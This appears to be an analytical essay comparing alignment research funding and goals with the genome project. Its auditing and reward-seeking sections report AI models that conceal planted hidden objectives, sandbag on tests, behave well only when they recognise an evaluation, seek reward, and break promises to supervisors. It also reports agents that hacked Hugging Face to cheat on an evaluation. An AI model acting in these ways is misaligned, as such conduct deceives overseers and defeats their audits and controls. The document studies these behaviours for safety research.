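ARIA planned to give the machine learning award of £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single organisation. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, then stopped the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. AI companies' ordinary models were improving so fast that he expected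 them to acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy and transport, but let existing projects finish. The programme had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI in secure facilities and release only products with proven limits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that the speed of AI progress had proved this assumption wrong.

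Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann's new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, no longer relied on timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. The programme would instead help make society more resilient, starting with software that can withstand cyberattacks. One possible demonstration, which Dalrymple had suggested in November 2025, was a firewall mathematically proven to work, which would protect power grids and water systems that send commands over the internet.

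The programme will end in late 2027. In Ammann's narrow sense, success means "credible proof points", examples of AI helping to verify systems that matter. As AI improves, she plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. That is sensible when nobody knows what AI will be able to do in a year, but it makes the goal harder to fail than the original. A secure firewall would also do less for alignment than a working gatekeeper. It could protect a water company from a misaligned AI system, but it wouldn't make that system do what its users intended.

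Safeguarded AI had the clearest tests of any of these goals, but ARIA changed it within two years. ARIA changed course because companies were about to build part of the product anyway and developers had released powerful AI without waiting for proofs, not because the tests failed. Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had committed to one design, ARIA could redirect its money while there was still time to use it.

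### What funders asked for

Most public calls for alignment research list topics or questions and let each applicant propose what to deliver, instead of specifying one shared product.

| Call | Money | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million expected over five months | Research on 21 topics, a few of them about measurement |
| The Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million in total | Projects on two broad questions |
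| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Grants of up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million | Research on understanding, predicting and controlling AI risks |
| ARIA, 2026 | Part of the £59 million programme | Verified security software, and attempts to break it |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant | Safety research on models that anyone can download |

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The research topics included finding inputs that make a model misbehave, detecting messages hidden in a model's written reasoning, and estimating the probability of failures too rare to find by random testing.

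The funder also wanted new benchmarks for interpretability, each made up of tasks that a good method should be able to solve, so that researchers would have a common way to compare their methods. NIH and DOE had set a target price and error rate for sequencing, but the funder did not set a target score for these benchmarks. It described its topics as the ones its staff knew best, not as the most important ones.

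UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these into narrower questions for each academic discipline and invites applicants to propose others.

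Individual projects did have to be specific. Applicants listed their deliverables and a timetable, and UK AISI pays them monthly after they report on their milestones. At the end, its staff review whether each project achieved the agreed outcomes. A group at Stanford, for example, is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and will check whether one change to a model's design makes training faster. UK AISI can judge whether the group did this work. But even if all the projects met their milestones, it would have no agreed way to measure how much progress they had made toward answering either question.

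The call attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, which it reports as $7.5 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the £27 million as awarded, though the earlier announcement described it as available. If the projects received all of it, the average grant was about £450,000.

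The Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's call for proposals together come to about $76 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's figures. The American genome programme received $134.8 million in 1991 alone, not adjusted for inflation. The $76 million excludes AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams, which may be much larger.

Newer calls follow the same pattern. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing for the Schmidt Sciences call, describes projects of one to three years on a broad range of risks. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab deliberately left its list of questions open but suggested some specific ones, such as whether developers can improve a model's ability to defend computers without making it much better at attacking them.

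The ARIA call, which closed in July 2026, came closest to commissioning a product. One group of teams would build security-critical software and prove that it met its specification, and another would try to break it. Outsiders can check both the proofs and the results of the attacks, but ARIA left it to applicants to propose which systems to verify.

There is little sign yet of regular, large public funding rounds. When UK AISI announced its 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

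## Could alignment research be given a goal as concrete as the genome sequence?

Alignment research as a whole probably can't have a goal that concrete, but parts of it could. The genome sequence was unusually easy to specify. The genome is finite and didn't change while laboratories were reading it, and they already had a method that worked on short pieces of DNA. Ten laboratories that each finished 1 Mb had finished 10 Mb between them. Any other laboratory could resequence a piece and count the mistakes, and people hunting for a disease gene could use the results long before the whole sequence was complete.

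### How alignment compares

The genome stayed the same while sequencing machines improved, but the models that alignment researchers study keep changing. Developers release new ones several times a year, and a method that works on one may fail on the next. For example, one way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Alignment researchers may therefore have to improve their tools just to learn as much about new models as they could about last year's.

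Alignment researchers have methods that work on a small scale, such as training one model to watch another, but they can't yet test these on models far more capable than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that point. By contrast, a laboratory that could sequence a thousand bases knew roughly what sequencing a million would involve.

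Results in alignment can't be added together to measure progress either. If one group stops a model from flattering its users and another stops it from cheating on tests, nobody can say, without a full list of possible faults, what fraction of the problem they have solved.

Outside checks are possible but less reliable than in genomics, because a model may behave differently when someone tests it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's tests and misbehaved in none of them. When researchers suppressed that recognition, it misbehaved in about 8 percent. A second laboratory repeating the original tests would also have found no misbehaviour.

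Alignment does best on partial results. A company can use a better monitor or a better test at once, whatever else remains unsolved.

### Does a field need a single goal?

Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left, let alone what would count as solving it. In January 2026 David Dalrymple of ARIA cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress. A month earlier the computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer". Lilian Coral called in Stanford Social Innovation Review for an international effort like the genome project to develop AI for public benefit, but she conceded that it had no "neat endpoint".

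This rules out "solve alignment" as a deliverable, as OpenAI's four-year deadline had already suggested, but smaller products are still possible. In its plans, the genome project promised a sequence that would help biologists study how cells work and why people fall ill. It never promised to explain either, and nobody had to agree on what it would mean to finish biology.

Companies have already met modest goals of this sort on the related problem of misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would build an internal method for getting around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this as completed in October, almost three months early, though the company judged the result itself.

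Two possible products of alignment research come closer to the genome sequence in scale. One is a catalogue of everything inside a model, and the other is a reliable way to find faults planted in a model.

### A catalogue of a model's parts

A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new one. A catalogue would describe what each neuron does, for example that one responds to text about the Titanic.

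For years most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to list. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network reacted to pictures of both cats' faces and car fronts, and researchers concluded that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron. They trained additional networks to separate a model's activity into features, which they would list instead of neurons. Developers fix the number of neurons when they design a model, but nobody knows how many features it has, so nobody could say when a list of features was complete.

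In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves appear to have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so some 65,000 to 130,000 halves would be unexplained. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of an older model's neurons interpretable.

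Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computations takes about as few neurons as learned features. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for instance, pushes a model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

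A funder would also need a standard for accepting an entry. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Another AI model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Another laboratory could repeat this test, and a funder could refuse to pay for entries that failed it, just as NHGRI gave no credit for bases below its standard. But random text makes the test easy, and a description would have to be much better to separate passages about the Titanic from passages about the Lusitania.

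The funder should also try the whole procedure on an untrained network, which is filled with random numbers and has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions.

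The job also keeps growing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The largest commercial models probably need far more, and each new one would need its own catalogue. AI agents could write the entries quickly, so checking them is a bigger problem than the labour of writing them.

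### Would a catalogue show that a model is safe?

A complete catalogue would not show this by itself. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A tendency to deceive people is probably at least as spread out, and every neuron involved could have an innocent description. Similarly, biologists studying common diseases had a nearly complete list of genes but could not learn from it how hundreds of small effects combine.

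Descriptions based on existing text may also fail when they are most needed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that serves one clear function across ten billion words of ordinary text could do something else in situations absent from that text.

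The companies best placed to build a catalogue have turned to other work. DeepMind's team wrote in 2025 that anything close to complete reverse-engineering was still "far out of reach". Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works at DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead. Cammarata's results suggest he was too pessimistic, but Anthropic's team announced a similar change of direction after those results came out. Lindsey explains that the team used to seek a full account of a model's mechanisms and now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Its researchers are needed to find out why particular models misbehaved and to catch misbehaviour that never appears in a model's written reasoning.

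Of the goals alignment researchers have discussed, a catalogue of the neurons in one model is probably the most like the genome sequence. It has a fixed number of entries, and other laboratories can check them. But it has the same weakness as the Protein Structure Initiative, which produced thousands of structures that most biologists had no immediate use for. A million neuron descriptions could not prevent a dangerous release until developers knew how to use them.

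### Auditing for planted faults

An audit tests whether people can find a model's hidden objective, which developers already need to do. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to please the automatic judges that companies use in training, including by exploiting the judges' biases. The researchers made up 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model on documents that described them. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, without access to its internal activity or training data, and failed.

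Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in a model that anyone can download. Two prompting methods had revealed something about the original model's biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts, but they almost never worked on the new model. A method that works on one model may therefore fail when the same fault is planted in another.

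Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. They trained models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train them not to confess. Using all four combinations for each behaviour produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

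The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits when it could only chat, and in 58 percent with its best tool. That tool had another AI model write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that looked inside the model generally helped less, and one made the agent considerably worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored good evidence that a tool turned up, or failed to pick it out from the noise.

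With the best tool, the agent found an average of 58 percent of the planted faults. It found more than 80 percent of those planted with documents, so it must have found only about 31 percent of those planted with example conversations.

AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty models with clean ones at UK AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on tests than they were capable of, and gave the clean ones harmless quirks as decoys. Another team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It judged one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would most often get two or three right.

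Newer tools may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into plain English, and auditing agents that used it beat those that did not. Anthropic used the system before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original and used the differences to find planted behaviour. This method works only if the auditor has an earlier version of the model to compare.

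### A sample five-year target

A funder could turn these experiments into a deliverable by combining AuditBench's scale with UK AISI's clean models. The table gives an example, with a deadline of December 2031.

| Term | Target | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One audited model, with its fault correctly described or a verdict that it is clean | AuditBench allowed ten guesses |
| Detection | At least 90% of 200 faulty models, and at least 80% for every method of planting | 58% overall, about 31% for faults planted with conversations |
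| False alarms | At most 5% of 200 clean models | 3 out of 3 in UK AISI's first phase |
| Cost | At most $1,000 per audit, including labour and computing | 48 person-hours per model at UK AISI |
| Outside check | A body that develops no models plants the faults and keeps the answers; two teams audit every model separately | UK AISI used separate teams and a referee |
| Renewal | New faults every year, in models less than a year old | None |

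The 80 percent minimum keeps auditors from passing by doing well only on easy faults. The number of models matters because small tests give uncertain results. If auditors find 180 of 200 faults, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and one team of auditors across all their games, which they say is too few for any statistical guarantee.

At $100 an hour, UK AISI's 48 hours per model would cost $4,800, so the price would have to fall almost fivefold to reach the $1,000 target. Two teams each auditing 400 models at that price would cost $800,000 a round. The research needed to pass the test would cost far more than the test itself.

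### Where the target would fail

The main weakness is that people chose the faults. The genome project's checkers resequenced the same DNA that biologists would use, so the error rate they found in a sample applied to the finished sequence. A planted fault only stands in for one that arises by accident, and AuditBench's results show how much the method of planting matters. Taylor and colleagues think their models could be harder to catch than accidental cases, because the team trained them directly to fool auditors. They could also be easier to catch, because a model with an accidental fault might reason about its strategy and adapt to the audit.

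Meeting the target would not certify a real model either. If 1 in 100 models has a serious hidden fault, auditors who exactly met the target would, among 1,000 models, catch 9 of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 15 percent of their warnings would be right, though a warning would still be a useful reason to look more closely.

If auditors tested 200 faulty models and missed none, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or roughly three divided by the number of models. That is far from the safety Russell has in mind. To show by this method that they miss fewer than one in a million, they would have to audit about three million faulty models without missing any.

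Auditors can also find a fault without being able to remove it, or remove one without being able to find it. At UK AISI, training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every model that had been underperforming. But it also improved some models without the fault, so it worked better as a repair than as a test. A funder that paid only for detection would not reward the repair.

Even so, this target seems more worthwhile than a catalogue. If the programme reached only 75 percent, developers would still have better auditing tools and several hundred test models for improving them further. Anthropic has already used methods from the 2025 experiment in its audits of real models.

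### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers can measure some faults without deliberately introducing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempts. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. In one test, a version of an OpenAI model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

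It is usually hard to tell a reward-seeking model from one that wants to help, because a sensible grader rewards helpful answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. They then asked both copies for code and calculated:

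grader gap = share of the first style in copy 1 − share of the first style in copy 2

If copy 1 used the first style 80 percent of the time and copy 2 used it 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored the grader and followed OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Late versions were also much more likely to break a promise to a supervisor if they had learned that graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost.

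They tested the measure on models whose habits they already knew. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, but it changed much less in another, which Redwood thought had absorbed the cheating less deeply. When they trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, the measure correctly showed which of the three each model favored on a set of short programming tasks.

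The grader gap is measured in points and other laboratories can reproduce it, so a funder could ask for a training method that keeps it under, say, 10. But a low gap would not rule out other bad motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks. A reader in an online discussion, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet trains models against it. If developers started doing so, models might learn to distrust the invented documents while still trying to please real graders. It is therefore safer to use the gap to compare training methods than to make lowering it a goal for developers.

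### When a precise number misses its object

This danger arises whenever people are rewarded for improving a measure, because they find ways to raise it without improving what it was supposed to stand for. DeepMind's interpretability team had the problem without anyone trying to cheat. In 2024 it judged its feature-finding networks mainly by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score was good for. When it tried using the features for practical tasks, such as building detectors that still worked on unfamiliar data, they mostly brought no advantage.

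A much more established number could mislead in the same way. Suppose AI companies agreed on capability limits for their models and passed each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They might measure capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4, so a lower score is better.

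Perplexity is exact and easy to calculate, and companies can compare it if they agree on the text and how to count words. But it misses much of what makes a model capable, such as how well it carries out a long task. Companies could also get around a perplexity limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow during that kind of training, so a limit meant to give safety work more time could make models harder to align.

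Even a perfect measure of this kind would measure only capability. An honest model and a deceitful one could have the same perplexity. Such a measure might help companies decide when to stop and check their safeguards, but they would still need another test of whether the safeguards worked.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents make concrete goals more valuable because they are best at clearly specified tasks where a program can score each attempt. An auditing target suits them well because they can plant faults, try thousands of variations on a tool and score the results against a known answer. The genome centres had to hire scores of technicians and buy robots for their repetitive work, whereas an alignment programme could expand mainly by buying computing power.

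But agents also exploit weak scoring faster than people do. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. A funder who used agents to pursue the auditing target would have to keep the answers on systems the agents could not reach, and have people examine any sudden improvement.

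Concrete goals could also draw people away from questions where nobody knows how to measure progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this is already happening in interpretability: when researchers try both to understand a model and to beat a benchmark, the benchmark crowds out understanding. Commenting on DeepMind's essay, Richard Ngo objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

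Both can be right if the concrete goal takes only part of the money. The genome programme used about 1 percent of NIH's budget in 1990, so almost all other biologists remained free to follow their own questions. Alignment research has much less money to divide. A single programme on the scale of the genome project would have spent the funding from both of the large 2025 calls for proposals within a year.
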